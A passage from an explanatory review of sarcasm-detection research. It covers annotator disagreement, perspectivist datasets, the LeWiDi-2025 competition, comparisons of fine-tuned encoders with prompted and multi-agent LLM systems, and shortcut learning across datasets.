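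In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) used 7,036 of these replies to study why sarcasm fails to come across. They focused on annoyance, which earlier work had linked to sarcasm. Both speakers and observers had also rated annoyance from 1 to 6.

In one item, the speaker has a date that evening and Steve asks, "oooh, what's the plan?" The speaker replies, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated the reply 6 for sarcasm but 2 for annoyance, and the observers rated it 1 for both. To measure such gaps, Jang and Frassinelli took the average distance between the speaker's rating and each observer's, divided it by 6 and subtracted the result from 1. The sarcasm ratings for this reply give 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, the lowest score possible.

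Observers can also perceive sarcasm where the speaker apparently intended none. In one example, Steve once spent half a year in Japan and keeps mentioning how people eat there, and the speaker replies, "That's cool to hear!" Observers rated the reply 6 for both sarcasm and annoyance, but the speaker rated it 1 for both and apparently meant it sincerely.

Across the corpus, observers agreed with speakers more closely when the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance were both high or both low. In those cases, observers who judged the annoyance correctly also tended to judge the sarcasm correctly. When the two ratings didn't match, as with the Malaysian dinner, judging the annoyance correctly no longer helped them judge the sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli conclude that observers lose an important clue when a speaker is sarcastic without seeming annoyed. Careless ratings could produce some of the same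 pattern, since a speaker who clicks the wrong number can create both a mismatch between the two ratings and a disagreement with observers.

Models had trouble with the same replies. The researchers split the ratings at 3.5 into two classes and balanced the classes. They fine-tuned two encoder models and tested four small generative models from 2024 with a zero-shot prompt. The table gives F1 scores (macro F1 for the encoder models) separately for replies where the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance matched and replies where they didn't.

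| Model | Match, observers' labels | Match, speakers' labels | Mismatch, observers' labels | Mismatch, speakers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The encoder models agreed more with observers' labels than with speakers' labels, while the generative models agreed more with speakers' labels, but only where sarcasm and annoyance matched. Even so, the fine-tuned BERT scored slightly higher against speakers' labels than the best generative model.

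Jang and Frassinelli think that generative models take the speaker's point of view by default. They told the two 3B models to predict what an observer called Sarah would say. The scores didn't improve, and the models' explanations still dealt mostly with the speaker's feelings. This is weak evidence for their view, because Sarah would have to think about the speaker's feelings too, and models this small may have failed to follow the instruction.

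Generative and encoder models both do worse on replies that divide people. When observers disagreed more, one generative model lost 0.18 on observers' labels and 0.12 on speakers' labels, while an encoder model lost 0.23 and 0.15. These figures don't really support the researchers' suggestion that generative models are more sensitive to disagreement among observers.

### Disagreement as information

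Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by majority vote and treat the outvoted labels as mistakes. A growing number of researchers keep every label instead, an approach called perspectivism. They argue that a reader who keeps differing from the majority in the same way isn't making random errors, and that a majority vote discards that reader's view.

In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba dataset, three annotators labelled the same 436 texts and called 41%, 46% and 31% of them sarcastic. The researchers questioned them afterwards and found that all three had noticed the same signs of sarcasm but needed different amounts of evidence before calling a text sarcastic.

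In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues looked for differences between groups of people. They asked 74 people from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States whether the replies in 3,000 post-and-reply pairs from Twitter and Reddit were ironic. About five people judged each reply, and at least one of them disagreed with the others on 67% of the replies. If five people labelled replies at random, each calling 31% ironic (about the rate in this corpus), at least one would disagree on 84%. The annotators agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

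The majority label also matched some groups' labels better than others'. The average kappa between an annotator's labels and the majority's was 0.49 for white annotators and 0.41 for Asian annotators. Men and women hardly differed on average. The groups were small, with 47 white and 18 Asian annotators, and a larger group has more influence on the majority label.

Frenda and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate BERT model on the labels of each group, such as women, Indians or people under 25. These models were mostly more confident than one trained on everybody's labels, which the researchers consider an advantage, although a confident model can still be wrong. Nine of the eleven group models had a lower F1 on their own group's labels than on the general majority's, perhaps because one or two people often decide the vote within a small group.

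*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger corpus that the same research programme produced later. It has 18,778 exchanges in nine languages and 94,342 labels from 506 people, along with information such as their age, nationality and employment. Many exchanges give readers little evidence for judging irony. In one that appears in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), someone recalls the days when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most annotators labelled the reply ironic, though it could be a plain question.

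To find out which groups disagree, Casola and colleagues used a polarisation index:

P = average over the groups of (agreement within the group) × (1 − agreement among all annotators)

In one exchange, a post curses Zeus for making its writer mortal and the reply joins in. Two men called the reply ironic and two women didn't. Agreement within each group is 1 and overall agreement is 0, so P is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If all four had agreed, P would be 0.

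With so few people per exchange, members of a group will often agree by chance, so Casola and colleagues also calculated the index for random groups of the same sizes. In English, the average was 0.25 for generations, compared with 0.21 for random groups, and 0.22 for men and women, compared with 0.20 for random groups. Age seems to matter, since the index was more than 10% higher for generations than for random groups in seven of the nine languages, but most of the measured polarisation would appear even if age had no effect.

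A model's labels can also match one group's judgments more closely than another's. In seven of the eight languages that Casola and colleagues compared, the labels of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, correlated better with those of younger annotators than with those of older ones.

### Predicting how people will disagree

If disagreement carries information, a good model should predict it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which was built on this idea. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, including MultiPICo and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. One task was to predict the spread of labels for each text, and the other was to predict the label a particular annotator had chosen.

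In an example from the sarcasm corpus, Steve says "hi!" and the speaker answers "hi". Four observers rated the answer 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the correct distribution is 50% on 1, 25% on 2 and 25% on 3. The organisers scored predictions by Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to match the correct distribution, multiplied by how far it moves. If a system put everything on 1, a quarter would have to move one step and another quarter two steps, for a distance of 0.75. If it put everything on 6, the distance would be 4.25. An ordinary accuracy score would treat guesses of 2 and 6 as equally wrong for someone who chose 1.

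MultiPICo has only two labels, so the organisers used Manhattan distance for it, the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If four of five people called a reply ironic and a system predicted an even split, the distance would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

For individual annotators, the score on the sarcasm corpus was the average error as a fraction of the rating scale, and the score on MultiPICo was the share of wrong labels. Lower scores are better throughout.

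| What the system predicts | Random guessing | Always the most frequent answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sarcasm ratings | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Spread of irony labels (MultiPICo) | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| One person's sarcasm rating | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| One person's irony label (MultiPICo) | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 |

On the sarcasm corpus, the best system's predictions differed from individuals' ratings by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for always giving the most frequent rating. On MultiPICo, it got 71% of individual labels right, while a program that always answered "not ironic" got 68%. No other team did significantly better than that program.

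The system that Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* did best on all four measures. They further trained Gemma-3-12B, a medium-sized generative model, to predict how a particular annotator would label a text. The prompt included labels that the annotator had given to other texts, about 29 on the sarcasm corpus and 16 on MultiPICo. To predict the spread of labels for a text, Sorensen and Choi pooled the model's predictions for everyone who had rated it.

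When the prompt included only one of the annotator's earlier labels, the error on individual sarcasm ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185. Leaving out the annotator's age and gender made no difference. On MultiPICo, which has more background information about annotators, leaving it out raised the error only from 0.289 to 0.295. This fits the *Yor-Sarc* finding, because a person's past labels reveal much more than their age or nationality about how much evidence they need to call something sarcastic.

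A model can also estimate the spread of ratings without predicting each annotator's rating. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) prompted a model to consider how different annotators might read a reply and then guess the distribution of their ratings. The team's distance on the sarcasm corpus was 0.928, which was better than always giving the most frequent answer but much worse than the winner's.

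Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test sets also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test whether a system can predict a new reader's judgments.

### Can anyone recover the intention from the text?

Some researchers doubt that a text alone contains enough information to identify intended sarcasm. If they are right, a low score may be due more to the data than to the model. The Malaysian dinner is a good example, since no reader could be expected to find sarcasm in it.

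Counts from Abu Farha and colleagues allow a rough test of whether missing information explains the systems' errors. The best English system made 167 errors. A majority of readers, who saw the same words, judged 89 of those texts correctly, so missing information can explain at most about half of the system's errors. In Arabic, readers were right on 195 of the system's 273 errors. Some of these correct judgments are luck, because readers who flag more texts as sarcastic will also catch more sarcasm. In each language, both the readers and the system misjudged 78 of the 1,400 texts.

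Missing context makes sarcasm harder to recognise, but seldom impossible. Abu Farha and colleagues also classified the sarcastic texts by what makes them difficult, and judged that 50 of the English ones require context about the speaker. Without that context, most readers still recognised the sarcasm in 36 of the 50, and the system recognised it in 21.

People still disagree when they can hear or see the speaker. MUStARD is a set of clips from television comedies, and Jang and Frassinelli report that two annotators who watched the video had a kappa of only 0.23 on most of them. In *ProSarc* (2026), two people who listened to 50 clips reached 0.34, although the researchers had picked the clips their detector was least sure about. For *Sarc7* (2025), four trained annotators sorted MUStARD clips into seven types of sarcasm and had the most trouble agreeing on the brooding, deadpan and polite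 types. *Sarc7* treats this difficulty as a realistic upper limit for models, but a model can exceed it by predicting the majority's label better than any one annotator does.

Information about the speaker's state of mind might help more. Jang and Frassinelli gave their generative models the speaker's own annoyance rating. On replies where sarcasm and annoyance didn't match, the score against speakers' labels rose by 0.14 for Qwen2.5-3B but fell by 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B.

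People recognise sarcasm much better when they know the writer's opinion. Neither the readers nor the system recognised the sarcasm in "Biden is a great President like none other we have had" when they saw it alone. In the paired task, which showed it next to the writer's plain version saying that Biden's ratings had taken another hit, the readers chose correctly but the best system did not.

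## How well do large language models classify sarcastic posts?

In experiments from 2024 and 2025, fine-tuning a small model on labelled posts usually worked about as well as prompting a much larger one, or better. Several groups have tried to improve the large models' performance with elaborate prompts, and they report results ranging from large gains to worse performance.

### SarcasmBench

*SarcasmBench*, from August 2024, compares eleven generative models with encoder models fine-tuned on each of six datasets. Eight of the generative models are small, with six to eight billion parameters. The others are GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 3 Haiku. In the zero-shot prompt, the researchers asked for only a label. For the few-shot prompt, they added two labelled posts from the training set, one sarcastic and one not, chosen for their similarity to the post being classified.

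Across the six datasets, a fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged an F1 of 0.725. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the generative models, averaged about 0.68 when given two examples. The table covers three of the datasets. IAC-V1 and IAC-V2 contain online debate posts labelled by readers, while iSarcasmEval, from SemEval-2022 Task 6, contains posts labelled by the people who wrote them.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, F1 | GPT-4 Turbo, no examples, F1 | GPT-4 Turbo, two examples, F1 | RoBERTa, accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo, two examples, accuracy |
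|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| IAC-V2 | 0.807 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.635 | 0.398 | 0.523 | 78.9% | 79.3% |

The other three datasets contain tweets. On a set that Ghosh and colleagues labelled by hashtag, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.822 without examples and RoBERTa scored 0.800. On the SemEval-2018 irony tweets, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.765 without examples, but only 0.683 with two examples. *SarcasmBench* counts both results as wins over RoBERTa, but its text gives RoBERTa's score as 0.640, while its table gives 0.720. RoBERTa did better than GPT-4 Turbo on Riloff's tweets, with 0.690, though the scores imply that this test set has only ten sarcastic tweets.

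RoBERTa's lead on iSarcasmEval may not be real. GPT-4 Turbo's figures are consistent with a test set of 299 posts, 38 of them sarcastic. Given two examples, it found 34 of the 38 and wrongly labelled 58 other posts as sarcastic, for an F1 of 0.523 on the sarcastic class. RoBERTa's precision of 66.4% and recall of 57.5% can't refer to that class, because they would imply an accuracy of about 91%, and its accuracy was 78.9%. The encoder scores, including RoBERTa's, look like averages over both classes. If GPT-4 Turbo's F1 were averaged the same way, it would be 0.695, higher than RoBERTa's 0.635.

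On IAC-V1, the same problem makes the generative models look better than they are. About 60% of the test posts seem to be sarcastic, so a program that labeled every post sarcastic would get an F1 of about 0.75. Llama 2 labeled almost every post sarcastic and scored 0.739.

Accuracy is the safer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo is three points more accurate than RoBERTa on IAC-V1, six points less accurate on IAC-V2, and equally accurate on iSarcasmEval. *SarcasmBench* concludes that fine-tuned models beat prompted ones, which is probably right for ten of the eleven generative models, but for GPT-4 Turbo it depends on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.523 on iSarcasmEval happens to equal that of the average single reader in Abu Farha and colleagues' study, who judged the full test set from which these posts come.

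Llama 3 8B, a small model, labelled nearly every post in iSarcasmEval sarcastic when it was given no examples. It caught all 38 sarcastic posts, but its accuracy was 13%. With two examples, it labelled most posts not sarcastic and caught only three of the 38. Its accuracy rose to 85%, still below the 87% that a program would get by never answering "sarcastic". Neither result is much evidence of whether the model can tell sarcastic posts from sincere ones.

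More examples didn't help GPT-4 Turbo either. Its average F1 was 0.645 with none, 0.675 with two and 0.643 with eight.

Some of the errors show models relying on stock phrases. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 all labelled "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" sarcastic, while the dataset labels it non-sarcastic. But most people would probably read the tweet as sarcastic too, and the dataset labels "i love doing laundry" sarcastic, although it looks at least as sincere.

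### Fine-tuning on Reddit comments

*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) compares fine-tuning with zero-shot prompting on the balanced politics portion of SARC, a Reddit corpus whose labels come from the "/s" marker. Each model received a thread and one reply, and classified the reply as sarcastic or not. The test set has 3,406 replies, half of them sarcastic, and the fine-tuned models were trained on about 10,000 others.

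The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and F1, given that half the replies are sarcastic.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Sarcastic replies caught | Sincere replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), zero-shot | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), zero-shot | 0.599 | 0.710 | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), zero-shot | 0.701 | 0.748 | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), zero-shot | 0.717 | 0.739 | 80% | 37% |
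| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), fine-tuned | 0.776 | 0.786 | 82% | 27% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.810 | 0.808 | 80% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13b, fine-tuned | 0.835 | 0.834 | 83% | 16% |

The best model was Llama-2-13b, which has 13 billion parameters. Gole and Miranskyy trained 108 versions of it with different settings. A typical version was about 82% accurate, so choosing the best one added little. Two passes through the training data worked better than four, which suggests that the models soon began to fit quirks of the training comments.

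An accuracy of 0.835 is about the same as the 83% that Khodak and colleagues' five human readers averaged on SARC's politics comments, and slightly below the 85% for their majority vote. The comparison is rough because the readers had the easier task of choosing between two replies, while the models judged each reply separately. However, the models had the advantage of training on 10,000 labelled comments from the same forum, which the readers were not given.

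GPT-4's 0.70 is not directly comparable with the 76.5% that Khodak and colleagues got by counting two-word phrases, because their program also chose between two replies. GPT-4 might well have done better if it had been given pairs.

### What fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuned Llama-2-13b was more accurate than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, although it caught slightly less sarcasm. It wrongly flagged 16% of the sincere replies as sarcastic, while GPT-4 flagged almost half of them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 labelled almost every reply as not sarcastic. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%.

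GPT-3.5 could probably detect some sarcasm before it was trained on a few thousand Reddit comments. It probably learned from them how often comments in this dataset are labelled sarcastic and how much evidence that label requires. Human annotators, such as the three who labelled the Yoruba dataset, also differ on these two points.

If this is right, a fine-tuned model should do much worse on a dataset that was labelled differently. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) reports such a drop for RoBERTa. When fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset, the model scored 0.78 on the author-labelled tweets of SemEval-2022 and 0.70 on the reader-labelled tweets of SemEval-2018. When fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored 0.43 in one direction and 0.55 in the other.

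Yi and colleagues also used three sets of debate posts, one with sarcasm in general, one with sarcastic rhetorical questions and one with sarcastic exaggeration. When RoBERTa was trained on one set and tested on another, it scored 0.70 to 0.79, only slightly lower than the 0.74 to 0.80 it scored when trained and tested on the same set. All three sets come from the same website and the same group of annotators. Changing the type of sarcasm therefore did much less harm than changing who wrote and labelled the posts. The experiment can't separate the effects of writing and labelling, because the tweets in the two SemEval sets differ in both style and labels.

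Even after fine-tuning, Llama-2-13b lacked some of the facts it needed. Someone replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to a post announcing that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Hillary Clinton. The model missed the joke, which probably depends on knowing that Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*. It also marked "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic, though many people sincerely believed that about the 2016 election. SARC's label for another reply, "ummmm, awesome!", is itself doubtful. The dataset lists it as sincere, presumably just because its writer left off the "/s".

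### Naming the type of sarcasm

Identifying the type of sarcasm in a remark is much harder than detecting it. Gemini 2.5 did best on the seven types in *Sarc7*, with a macro F1 of only 0.37. Random guessing would score about 0.14 if all seven types were equally common. The annotators also had trouble agreeing, so some of the model's answers that were marked wrong may be defensible readings.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

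Chain-of-thought prompts mostly lowered the scores in *SarcasmBench*, even though they work well for mathematics and Grice described the interpretation of irony as a series of inferences. GPT-4 Turbo's average F1 fell from 0.684 with two plain examples to 0.647 with two that included worked-out reasoning. Mistral-7B's fell from 0.558 to 0.475, and Qwen 2 7B's from 0.531 to 0.397.

*SarcasmBench* explains this by arguing that people grasp sarcasm all at once, by intuition, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't suit it. A simpler explanation may be that a model that has to write a paragraph about possible sarcasm will usually find some, even in sincere posts. On iSarcasmEval, GPT-4 Turbo with plain examples found 34 of the 38 sarcastic posts and wrongly flagged 58 sincere ones. With reasoning, it found 33 and wrongly flagged 97.

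Reasoning also helped some of the weakest models. On IAC-V1, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.213 to 0.571. With plain examples, it had labelled almost every post sincere, so it benefited from labelling more posts sarcastic. This fits the idea that reasoning mainly makes models more likely to label posts sarcastic, and that whether this helps depends on how often they already did so.

Two of the people behind *SarcasmBench* also worked on SarcasmCue, a set of four methods that give the model something more specific to think about than "step by step":

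- Chain of Contradiction asks the model for the surface sentiment of the text, then for the writer's true intention, and then whether the two conflict.
- Graph of Cues lets the model move from one clue to another, such as word choice, context or emotion, until it is ready to decide.
- Bagging of Cues has the model judge the text several times, each time with a different selection of clues, and takes a majority vote.
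- Tensor of Cues turns the clues into numerical representations and combines those, so it involves more than writing a prompt.

Chain of Contradiction and Graph of Cues prompt a model to work through the clues in sequence, while Bagging of Cues does not, so comparing them can help show whether the sequence matters. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on GPT-4o with four datasets. A plain prompt had an average macro F1 of 0.678, and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt lowered it to 0.557. Chain of Contradiction raised it to 0.707, while Graph of Cues (0.683) and Bagging of Cues (0.681) made almost no difference. The best of the three methods reasons in a fixed order, which doesn't support the view that sarcasm resists step-by-step reasoning. The choice of steps apparently matters more than whether the model reasons in steps.

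Yi and colleagues' method, IDADP, also combines several prompts, but in another way. It gives the model three differently worded prompts and takes the majority answer. The first has the model identify which part of the text means the opposite of what it says. The second lists conditions under which a text is *not* ironic. The third has the model estimate the probability that the text is ironic, and counts it as ironic only if that probability is at least 0.7. The last two seem well designed to prevent false alarms. Yi and colleagues report that IDADP beat six other zero-shot methods on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but in Zhou and colleagues' comparison it averaged 0.674, no better than the plain prompt.

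### Prompts that explain a theory

Grice's maxims and Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory both describe how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of one of these theories into the prompt and told the model to reason according to it. They did not tell the model which kind of implied meaning a question involved.

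The test was a set of very short stories with multiple-choice questions. In one story, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The model has to choose what he means, and the options include that he doesn't want to listen to the arguments and that he enjoys them.

| Accuracy on the irony questions | Answer only | Step by step | Grice | Relevance theory |
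|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Both theories improved every model's performance and brought GPT-4o up to the level of the people who answered the same questions in an earlier study. Grice's theory did at least as well as relevance theory throughout, but this isn't evidence that Grice was right about irony. Sato and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained more about Grice.

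Sato and colleagues also tried irrelevant and invented theories, because any impressive-sounding instruction might have had the same effect. Across the test's five kinds of question (irony, metaphor, indirect requests, white lies and broken maxims), GPT-4o scored 0.877 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Telling it to think in line with graph theory lowered this to 0.840. But telling it to follow the invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" gave 0.900, practically the same as the 0.902 from merely naming Grice's theory. A full summary of Grice's theory gave 0.940, while a full summary of the invented one, which holds that meaning depends on how far apart the speakers stand, gave 0.869. So naming Grice's theory did little by itself, but explaining its content helped.

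Reasoning helped GPT-4o on the stories but hurt it on social media posts, perhaps because the tests differ. Each irony question in the stories contains an ironic remark, and the model only has to work out what it means, so a tendency to look for hidden meanings does no harm. Collections of posts include many sincere ones, and the same tendency leads the model to label some of them sarcastic. Sato and colleagues did not test their Gricean prompts on posts, so their results don't show whether the prompts would help there.

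### Dividing the work among agents

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) introduces WM-SAR, a multi-agent system that uses GPT-4.1-mini for all its language processing. Several copies of the model each get their own prompt and part of the job. The system checks for a clash between what a text says and what people would normally think of the situation.

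One of the posts they tested reads: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." WM-SAR handled it as follows:

1. The first agent rated the literal wording on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). It gave 0.80.
2. Another agent imagined a situation in which somebody might write this, including who is talking to whom and what has just happened.
3. A third agent rated how people would normally judge that situation, on the same scale, and also gave 0.80.
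4. The program subtracted the second rating from the first: 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. It also checked whether one rating was positive and the other negative, and they weren't.
5. A further agent rated how well the post fitted a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1, and gave 0.10.
6. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula with weights learned from labelled posts, turned these numbers into a probability of sarcasm. It came out low, and WM-SAR answered "not sarcastic".

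The dataset labels the post as sarcastic. The error began at step 2, where the agent had to guess the situation from the post alone. Praise suggests a situation that deserves praise, so the system had no clash to find. Inoshita and Mizuno acknowledge that their method is prone to miss this kind of sarcasm. People who weren't at the opera would also have difficulty telling whether "What a brilliant performance" was sarcastic.

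WM-SAR learned not to treat every mismatch as sarcasm. In another post, someone politely apologises for butting into a debate about evolution. The wording scored 0.10 and the situation 0.60, a difference of 0.50, but the intention score was only 0.10, and the system correctly classified the post as sincere. The intention score mattered most overall, and removing it reduced performance far more than removing the measures of mismatch did. This makes the design look less novel, since asking a model how sarcastic the writer's intention appears is close to using a plain prompt.

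The full WM-SAR system averaged a macro F1 of 0.750 on three datasets, compared with 0.730 for a plain prompt to GPT-4.1-mini. On IAC-V1, which had about 200 test posts, the difference in accuracy was four posts. WM-SAR also had an advantage over the plain prompt because it learned its weights and cut-off from each dataset's labels. It took 7.7 seconds per post, while the plain prompt took 0.9.

RAM-SD, a system Zhou and colleagues built on GPT-4o, uses labelled posts more directly. For each new post, it retrieves the three most similar sarcastic posts and the three most similar sincere ones from the training data, and GPT-4o explains their labels. A planner then selects whether to search for broken expectations, outside knowledge or just obvious irony. The plan determines which agents examine the post, and a final prompt weighs their findings.

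RAM-SD raised the average macro F1 on four datasets from 0.678 to 0.777, a far larger gain than WM-SAR's. Retrieval accounts for only part of the gain, as RAM-SD still scored 0.751 without the labelled examples. The gains were very uneven, with macro F1 rising from 0.658 to 0.693 on MUStARD, the television clips, but from 0.632 to 0.871 on the SemEval-2018 tweets. The 0.871 can't be quite right, because macro F1 with two classes is never higher than accuracy if the system labels every post, and RAM-SD's accuracy on those tweets was 0.863. The error is small, and accuracy still rose by 22 points.

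Retrieval can also cause RAM-SD to misclassify tweets. One tweet in the SemEval set teases a radio network about people who refer to themselves in the plural, and its label is "not ironic". RAM-SD retrieved tweets that looked similar but mocked other Twitter users. The planner therefore suggested "indirect mockery", the agents found mild signs of it, and the final prompt gave an 85% probability of sarcasm. None of the agents was assigned to challenge this interpretation. Of RAM-SD's errors on the SemEval set, 97% were non-ironic tweets classified as sarcastic.

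### Do the gains hold up in other hands?

Zhou et al. and Inoshita and Mizuno both tested several of the same methods on IAC-V1, IAC-V2 and the SemEval-2018 tweets. The next table gives the average macro F1 over those three datasets. Leaving out MUStARD changes the GPT-4o averages a little.

| Method | Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o | Inoshita and Mizuno, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, for comparison | 0.699 | 0.713 |
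| Plain prompt | 0.684 | 0.730 |
| Chain of Contradiction | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| Graph of Cues | 0.686 | 0.698 |
| Bagging of Cues | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| CAF-I (several agents) | 0.768 | 0.643 |
| RAM-SD | 0.806 | not tested |
| WM-SAR | not tested | 0.750 |

All three SarcasmCue methods beat the plain prompt in one study and did worse than it in the other. CAF-I, an earlier multi-agent system by some of the people who made RAM-SD, gained eight points in their own test and lost nine in Inoshita and Mizuno's. The two teams used different models and test posts, and a prompt written for one model may not suit another. But each team's own system scored highest in its own tests, and neither RAM-SD nor WM-SAR was tested independently here.

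With a plain prompt, the small, cheap GPT-4.1-mini beat GPT-4o by almost five points and did slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT. On the SemEval tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.632 with a plain prompt in Zhou and colleagues' tests, lower than GPT-4.1-mini's 0.698. Some of RAM-SD's gain may come from comparison with a weak baseline.

Inoshita and Mizuno also ran WM-SAR with other sizes of the same model. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest, averaged 0.646. The full GPT-4.1 averaged 0.751, only 0.001 more than the mini version, so using a stronger model than mini brought almost no improvement. The limit could be WM-SAR's design, or it could be the posts, many of which don't contain enough information for anyone to be sure. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments, and much more capable ones have followed. Those may depend less on special prompts, but they can't recover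 a situation that the writer left out, and without fine-tuning or labelled examples they still have to guess how much evidence a particular dataset's annotators required to call a post sarcastic.

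## Do high scores show understanding or shortcuts?

A detector can score well without understanding sarcasm if the sarcastic texts in its dataset differ from the sincere ones in some other way. Researchers look for these shortcuts mainly by testing a trained model on a different dataset. Some also change a few words in a text or examine the model's internals.

### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a researcher collects 500 sarcastic comments from a football forum and 500 sincere ones from a cookery forum, then fine-tunes a model on 800 of them. Fine-tuning strengthens any feature that predicts the label, and words such as "referee" and "oven" predict it almost perfectly. The model will do very well on the other 200 comments because they come from the same two forums. But it will probably call a sincere comment about a referee sarcastic. On a new set in which half of each forum's comments are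 sarcastic, it would be right about 50% of the time.

Real datasets can have the same flaw. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a collection of genuine and fake news in which every genuine article comes from Reuters. A fine-tuned encoder model had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on articles held back from training, and so did two simple programs that count words and two-word phrases. Those programs can't check facts, so they had probably learned to recognize Reuters articles.

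Word counting also works well on sarcasm. On the SemEval-2018 irony tweets, Haroon's encoder model had a macro F1 of 0.688 and the word-counting programs 0.66. On the debate posts of Sarcasm Corpus V2, the encoder scored 0.788 and the better program 0.73. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on both, so counting words is enough to get at least four-fifths of the encoder's lead over guessing. The encoder may not rely on the same words, but it could reach its score by doing little more than counting words. Length is another possible clue in the debate posts, where sarcastic posts average 42 words and sincere ones 56.

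Some of these words are fair clues, though. *PragMatch* (2026), a test of models that read images and text together, inserts words like "haha" and "wow" into captions to see whether the models change their answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched its answer to "sarcastic" when the only change was a "lol" added to the caption. A person might do the same, since "The weather is nice lol" sounds less sincere than "The weather is nice." Canned laughter in a television clip is a clearer example of a shortcut, because the speaker's words mean the same without it.

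### Testing on a different dataset

Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three encoder models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on each of four datasets, then tested them on the other three. The datasets were their own Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, the television clips of MUStARD, the debate posts of Sarcasm Corpus V2 and the author-labelled tweets of SemEval-2022. They balanced the classes, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

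The table gives BERT's F1 scores. For the conversational corpus, it uses the observers' labels.

| BERT fine-tuned on | Same dataset | Conversations | Television | Debates | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, with the situation described | 0.73 | – | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Conversations, reply only | 0.70 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Television, last line only | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
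| Debates | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 |
| Tweets | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – |

No model scored above 0.59 on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Scores were highest when models were trained and tested on the debate posts, but BERT trained on those posts did worse than guessing on every other dataset.

The conversational corpus transferred best for all three models. Jang and Frassinelli attribute this to how they collected it rather than to its size, since the debate set is about twice as large. Even so, models trained on the conversational corpus averaged only 0.54 to 0.56 on the other datasets.

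Some of the failures also occurred because the models had hardly learned the task. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored between 0.41 and 0.44 after training on the television clips or the tweets, even when the test came from the same dataset, so their results can't show whether learning transfers. The television set has only 690 clips, and Jang and Frassinelli went through the training portion twice in batches of 64. This updates a model's weights about 14 times, compared with about 190 for the debate posts.

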